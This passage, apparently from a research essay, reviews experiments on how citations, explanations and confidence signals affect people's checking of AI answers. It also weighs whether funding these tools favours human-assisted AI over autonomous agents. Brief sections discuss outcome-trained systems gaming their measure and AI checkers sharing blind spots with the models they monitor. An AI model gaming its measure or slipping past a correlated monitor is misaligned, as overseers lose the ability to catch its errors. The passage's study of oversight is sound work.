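The tax nearly disappears, although the last row probably exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee ran that version themselves, and they note that it had no chain of thought before its proof, which may have hurt its performance. They also did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time, so a faithful translation could contain a proof unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. The translated proof is a justification, and its value depends on whether a reader can use it to find mistakes.

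### What the pooled experiments found

In most experiments on this question, a person receives an AI's advice and makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

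Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to either comparison, and they suggested that researchers put less emphasis on both. But results varied widely between experiments, so explanations could help in some settings and do harm in others even if their average effect is near zero.

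Feedback may explain some of the variation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and recorded whether participants found out the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), though that estimate comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit.

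A plausible interpretation is that people need to find out when a good-sounding explanation came with a wrong answer. But none of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The accountant also gets such feedback slowly.

A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

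This evidence is not conclusive, because the analysis compares different experiments, tests many features without correcting for their number, and cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effects of other features those experiments shared. People with AI may also have outperformed people alone by accepting more answers from a mostly reliable AI rather than by catching more errors.

### Explanations that increase acceptance

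Kim and colleagues, whose experiment on links is described above, also varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation. They produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, so the explanations were justifications for assigned answers. The percentages cover all four combinations.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
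|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people catch errors, but adding an explanation cancelled most of that improvement. Explanations also lowered people's stated likelihood of asking a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers without links.

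As with the highlights in *HoT*, the effect on overall accuracy depends on p, the share of answers that are right. From the unrounded figures for answers without links,

ΔH = 11.0p − 4.6(1 − p)

in percentage points, which is positive whenever p is above about 30%. By this measure, explanations help with almost any system worth using, even though people miss more of its errors. The break-even point may differ for easier questions, but a rise in overall accuracy is clearly poor evidence that explanations help people check.

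Palod and colleagues compared all three kinds of explanation. They gave participants eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems themselves. One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, a justification that a different model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column shows the share of responses in which people found the text helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

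| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Justification | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and justifications persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for justifications but not for chains of thought, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The arguments for and against look best, because only they and the summary reduced acceptance of wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

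People rated the justification most helpful for showing how the AI had reached its answer, although it was written by a model that had not produced the answer. They rated the chain of thought least helpful, and it was the only one of these texts that the answering model wrote while working towards its answer. A company that relied on user ratings to choose its explanations would probably choose justifications.

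### When checking is cheap

Explanations can also make people less likely to accept wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that this depends on how much effort it takes to check them. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it and may just accept the answer. According to the paper, most earlier experiments used explanations that were about as demanding as the tasks, which would explain why they found no benefit. Explanations did reduce overreliance when checking them was much easier than doing the task.

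In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could see the mistake by comparing the two numbers. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, against 83% of those with consistent explanations. Most people still missed or disregarded the contradictions, and the researchers had not planned which explanations would contain one. But the difference is consistent with the argument that people rely less on wrong answers when mistakes take less effort to check.

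An explanation that is easy to check must still tell people something new to be useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to estimate how much explanations could add to what people already knew. All three types of explanation improved people's accuracy at detecting deceptive texts. Explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the reanalysis indicates that these explanations contained little useful information that people lacked.

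The paper suggests that developers could first observe how people decide without explanations, then choose explanations that supply what those people miss. For invoices, that might mean leaving out the contract price, which the accountant will look up anyway, and pointing to the amendment on page 48, which the accountant tends to overlook.

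## Does investing in these components favour assistance over autonomy?

A government, company or charity that wants AI to help people decide, instead of deciding for them, could pay for better citations, confidence displays and explanations. This would be a form of differential development, and the case for it has five premises:

1. The component improves people's judgement.
2. It adds little to agents.
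3. The work behind it does not help agents in another form.
4. Too little of it would get built without the extra money.
5. People will still be the ones who check.

Investing in a component does not favour assistance over autonomy if the component, or the work behind it, helps agents as much as people. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom calls developments that advance attack and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, though he notes they may have other benefits. A citation tool that helps people and agents equally may likewise be worth building for other reasons. Investment also changes little if companies would have built the component anyway, and any advantage for assistance is temporary if people stop checking AI output.

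*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) lists three kinds of technology that may be worth speeding up: defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes for risky ones. An invoice assistant could be a substitute for an invoice agent, and a tool that exposes an agent's mistakes could be a safety technology. The approach works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are sometimes possible. An earlier version, *Differential technology development* (2022), says the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is relevant here because companies already use agents.

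In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin applies the idea to assistance by recommending that people build AI tools rather than highly autonomous agents. He argues that a tool that responds regularly to its user's intent would not do anything catastrophic unless the user wanted it to. The criticism he found most compelling is that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow down the dangerous ones. Better citations don't slow down agents, so they could only be part of the answer.

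### Gains for people and gains for agents

In experiments, links to good sources and retrieved passages have helped people judge more accurately. But the AI answers in those experiments were often wrong, and checking can make judgements less accurate when the system is rarely wrong. The accountant who caught 6 of 10 errors and wrongly rejected 2 of 90 right answers raised the share of correct judgements by 4 percentage points. With a system that is right 99% of the time, checking with the same catch and rejection rates would lower that share by 1.6 points, because there would be few errors to catch and many right answers to reject.

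*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a similar change in "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to look for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that people who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to check it.

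Accountants may be better placed than chess players, because they can know things the system cannot look up, such as a price agreed by phone. Missing a wrong invoice can also cost more than querying a right one. If it costs at least four times as much, checking is worthwhile even when the system is right 99% of the time, not counting the accountant's time.

Gwern argues that an agent can match any tool, since it can always just report its findings, and that it acts better when it understands its surroundings better. This suggests that agents could use almost anything that improves a tool's information, but it doesn't suggest that they gain much from a given component. For example, a citation reward made little difference late in DR Tulu's training, while written reasoning has become part of how models work. Developers therefore have to measure ΔA for each component.

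Agents may even become customers for some of these components, such as provenance records. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that persuasion will stop working as people leave more of their buying to software agents, and that these agents will pay extra for certified data. However, the shopping agents that chose worse products from familiar sites are a reason to doubt that agents are so hard to persuade.

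### Spending on signals and spending on displays

Work on a component can help agents even if they never use the finished component. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who distinguishes tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would be best. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, and an agent carries out the action. Money spent on improving the calculation therefore helps agents as well as tools, unlike money spent on improving the summary.

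Spending on the five components divides in roughly the same way:

| Component | Work that agents can reuse | Work that mainly helps people |
|---|---|---|
| Source citation | Finding a document that supports the claim | Footnotes and link previews |
| Quoted evidence | Finding the exact passage | A viewer that shows the passage beside the claim |
| Provenance record | Logging sources and changes | A timeline or diagram of the log |
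| Uncertainty signal | Giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones | Wording, colours and percentages |
| Explanation | Reasoning that leads to better answers | A summary of what the reader is likely to miss |

Recent proposals include both kinds of work. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes AI tools that could help people work out what to trust. One is a cite-checker, a button that checks whether a paper says what an author claims it says and shows the quotations side by side. Only people need the side-by-side view, but an agent could use the automated judgement behind it. CaRR's judge similarly checked cited pages during training.

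Forethought also proposes "provenance tracing", in which software would break documents into individual claims, follow each one through its citations to the original data, and score the reliability of every link. A reader could hover over a claim and see where it came from. But Forethought expects the system to be most powerful as a foundation for other applications, and suggests that AI models that retrieve documents could be among its first users. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* similarly argues for attaching records of origin and authorship to information, because these records make many later uses of the information more valuable. Both proposals may be good for society, but most of the money would go to signals and records that agents can use too.

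Displays can also help agents indirectly by producing training data. When an accountant opens a clause and corrects the system, the correction is an example of expert judgement. WebGPT's developers collected such judgements deliberately, and its references made them easier to collect. Experts who check AI output create the data later used to automate their work, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". A funder could reduce this risk by supporting viewers that run on the user's own computer and send nothing back. A company that sells both assistants and agents has an incentive to collect the corrections.

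Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for the research organisation Ought, distinguish supervising a system's process from supervising its outcomes. To find out whether iron supplements help someone, a process-based system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial, estimate its risk of bias and combine those that pass. A person can judge each step. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer supervising the process because it suits questions whose outcomes take decades to appear and gives the system no outcome measure to game.

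Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect strong pressure to train the whole system on its final results, because this usually improves whatever score the developers measure. The steps then gradually lose their separate meanings. They place WebGPT between process-based and outcome-based systems, since it followed a recognisable research process but could learn its search strategies from ratings of its answers. A funder might therefore pay for readable steps that another developer later turns into something that works better but that nobody can read. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that this pressure would be weaker if process-based systems performed better, and that an advanced one might reject changes that made it harder to understand. The second suggestion is more speculative, as they acknowledge that it would apply only to individual systems and would need a fairly clear line between readable and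 unreadable parts.

Displays are therefore the safest choice for a funder who does not want to help agents, but the evidence that they improve judgement is mixed. For example, highlights made students miss more errors. Displays also need a good signal, since misplaced hedges can mislead people, and an agent could reuse the work that goes into improving that signal.

The most promising projects for this purpose therefore make signals that are already good easier for people to use. Retrieved passages, which saved people time, are one such signal. Experiments that count the errors people catch are also promising, because their results are mostly about people.

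### Who would pay for them anyway?

Several kinds of customer have different reasons to pay for these components. A court may penalise a lawyer who cites a case that does not exist, so law firms have a reason to buy tools that make checking faster. Publishers want readers to visit their sites, and a prominent link serves that purpose whether or not the page supports the claim. When something has gone wrong, regulators often want to know what happened, and a complete log may be enough for that. Commercial and legal demand could therefore lead to investment in links, logs and specialist checking tools without producing much that helps an ordinary user notice a wrong answer.

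Consumers may even reward products for the wrong features. People have favoured responses with irrelevant citations, and Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the answers included random citations.

Forethought expects that most people will not care enough to seek out such tools. Cost is also an obstacle. Software that flags misleading language in everything a person reads might make five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence. At 20 sentences a page and 30 pages an hour, it would use 3 million tokens an hour. Forethought put the price of this in late 2025 at a minimum of $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. A note shared by thousands of readers is much cheaper per person, so platforms could build such tools in. Experts could also use them on everyone's behalf, much as meteorologists turn satellite data into forecasts for the public.

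The best argument for outside funding is that many of the benefits go to people who never use the tools. Writers have less reason to mislead anyone if they know that readers can easily check their claims. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) hope that this could move society towards an equilibrium that rewards honesty. A company cannot charge for most of that benefit, so it will tend to invest too little.

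Changing who pays for mistakes could be more effective than a grant. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, a firm that uses agents chooses its checking budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L

Here C(B) is the cost of checking, L is the amount of work the agents do, and s is the share of that work the firm can verify, which rises with the budget. The factor τ measures how well the agents' goals match people's, and the last factor, ℓ, is the price the firm pays for harm from unverified work. If ℓ is zero, everything after the first term disappears and the firm spends as little as it can on checking. A higher ℓ makes a larger budget worthwhile.

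Buterin would place much of this liability on users, because he expects developers to respond with products that keep their customers out of trouble. He accepts that some users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service may have to share the liability. But liability creates demand for the cheapest kind of checking, which may be done by another model rather than a person.

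### Who will do the checking?

Suppose a second model opens the contract, compares the clause with the invoice and sends only the doubtful cases to the accountant. The citation is still useful, but that model now reads it, and the accountant sees the display much less often.

Speed is one reason to expect this. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading system in which human oversight takes half the time, so faster software can at most double its speed. The faster the software becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. Customers also want agents, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

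Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 10% of invoices wrong. If a second model misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of the invoices have an undetected error. If both models tend to misread the same clauses and the second misses four-fifths of the errors, 8% of the invoices do. The earlier results give some reason for concern, since automated checkers did no better than chance at finding claims that a model had made from memory.

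But people also miss many errors, even with links to good sources, so a second model only has to catch more of them than a tired accountant would. Even people who favour assistance leave room for a model to do the checking. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, wants AI to be a "bicycle for the mind", not a car in which the user falls asleep. Yet he suggests that when an agent reaches the limit of what it may do alone, an independent model could sometimes confirm the action instead of a person. Forethought also expects its tools to matter later, when AI systems may navigate information on people's behalf.

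Human checking could also decline because fewer people know how to do it. Junior accountants learn to spot bad invoices by processing ordinary ones, and Catalini and colleagues expect agents to take over this kind of entry-level work. They recommend simulated practice to replace the lost experience. A display that shows the evidence but hides the system's verdict could provide this practice, though someone would have to test whether it teaches the skill.

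The case for investment doesn't require people to check everything. An accountant could review the invoices the second model flags and a random sample of those it approves. The company would need the sample to learn whether both models were making the same mistake. Each use of the display would then affect decisions about many other invoices. Because the accountant has to find errors that a model missed, links to the original documents and passages from them would be more useful than the second model's explanation of why an invoice looked fine.

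### Do better citations make people readier to delegate?

A component could meet all five conditions and still speed up the adoption of agents. If citations lead people to trust a system more, those people may decide that it can work without their involvement.

There is evidence for both steps of this objection. On the first step, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who knew they had information about personality fit that the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI 81.3% of the time when they saw brief reasoning and 77.3% when they saw none. Longer reasoning had about the same effect as brief reasoning.

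On the second step, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that the more strongly people believed the AI would be right, the more likely they were to hand over a decision. This link held for grammar, travel and visual questions, but was weakest for visual ones, where people already delegated often. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier work in which trust was the factor most closely correlated with willingness to delegate. None of these studies changed a display and then measured how many tasks people handed over.

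On the other hand, people who trust a system often keep control of it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. They kept control in 79.3% of the trials where they reported high trust. But the same data also support the objection, because the reported figures imply that people delegated fully in 45 of 217 high-trust trials (21%) and in only 3 of the other 175 (2%).

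Stakes also affect what people are willing to delegate. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), 20 students completed five everyday tasks with an agent. They gave it wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to others. They also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if the result was good. Previews are therefore one display people may continue to want from agents.

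Better checking can also give people a reason not to delegate, if it shows that the system is worse than they thought. The evidence for this is thinner. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This suggests that doubt leads people to check the evidence, but it doesn't show that checking makes them refuse to delegate. PaperTrail lowered trust, but participants relied on its drafts as much as before.

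Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse the question mathematically. In their model, a worker can do a task alone, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If the worker checks and redoes whatever looks wrong, the chance of a right result is

P = pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ × p_w

where pₐ is the AI's accuracy, p_w is the worker's own accuracy and φ is the share of the AI's errors that the worker detects. In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Delegation improves accuracy only if the worker detects at least 38% of the errors.

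Workers also care about effort, so they may start delegating too early. With the paper's settings, a worker who is quick at the task does it alone at first. As checking becomes easier, they start delegating once they would detect about 35% of the errors, and accuracy drops slightly, from 75% to 74%. If they later detect 60%, it rises to 81%. A slow worker delegates from the start. When checking is hard, they don't check and accuracy is only 65%, so better checking can only help them.

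In the model, a greater ability to check never reduces delegation, which supports the objection. But the worker in the basic version already knows how accurate the AI is, so checking cannot reveal that it is worse than expected. Huang and colleagues also find that workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much, while those who underestimate it do more of the work themselves. By the same logic, a component that corrects an overestimate could reduce delegation, and one that inflates trust would increase it.

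The paper illustrates the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI's output in 15. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time. This fits the pattern of a worker who saves effort but catches too few errors, although the two-case drop from working alone could easily be due to chance.

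An increase in delegation therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether these components favour assistance or autonomy. A citation that persuades people without helping them catch errors moves them towards unchecked delegation. If a citation makes errors easier to find, people may also delegate more but still check the work. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding workers for checking makes this outcome more common, provided the employer can observe the checking. Employers could easily count clicks on a source, but a click is poor evidence that anyone has read it.

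### Two projects of equal cost

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. Project A raises people's accuracy by 6 percentage points and agents' success by 1 point. Project B raises people's accuracy by 4 points and agents' success by 5. All the numbers here are illustrative. The funder could compare the projects by the gain for people (ΔH), the gain for people minus the gain for agents (ΔH − ΔA), or the ratio of the two gains (ΔH ÷ ΔA). The table adds Project C, which costs the same but raises people's accuracy by 2 points and agents' success by 0.2.

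| Project | Gain for people | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 1.8 | 10 |

Project A beats project B on all three measures. If A is unavailable, whether B is worth funding depends on the measure. B helps people by 4 points but helps agents more, so a funder who wants to favour assistance would reject it. The choice between B and C also depends on the measure, because B has the larger gain for people and C has the better difference and ratio. The ratio is a poor measure for choosing projects because it ranks C above A, although C helps people least. It is also undefined if the gain for agents is zero.

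A more flexible measure is

V = ΔH − w × ΔA

where w is how much the funder dislikes a one-point gain for agents compared with how much they value a one-point gain for people. If w is 0, only people's gains count, and if w is 1, V is the difference. If the funder welcomes progress in agents, w is negative. Project B becomes the better choice than A only when w is below −0.5, which means that a point for agents is worth more than half as much as a point for people. With A unavailable, B is still worth funding if w is below 0.8 and the gain justifies the cost.

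The measure should also account for how often people and agents do the work. If accountants judge 1,000 invoices a month and agents process 20,000, project A leads to 60 more correct judgements by accountants and 200 more correct results from agents. Project A raises accountants' accuracy by more percentage points, but agents produce most of the extra correct results.

These figures assume the project does not change who does the work. If project A's display led the accountants to hand 300 of their 1,000 invoices to an agent, the 6-point gain would apply to only 700, giving 42 more correct judgements instead of 60. Whether the other 300 turned out better or worse would depend on how the agent's accuracy compared with the accountants'.
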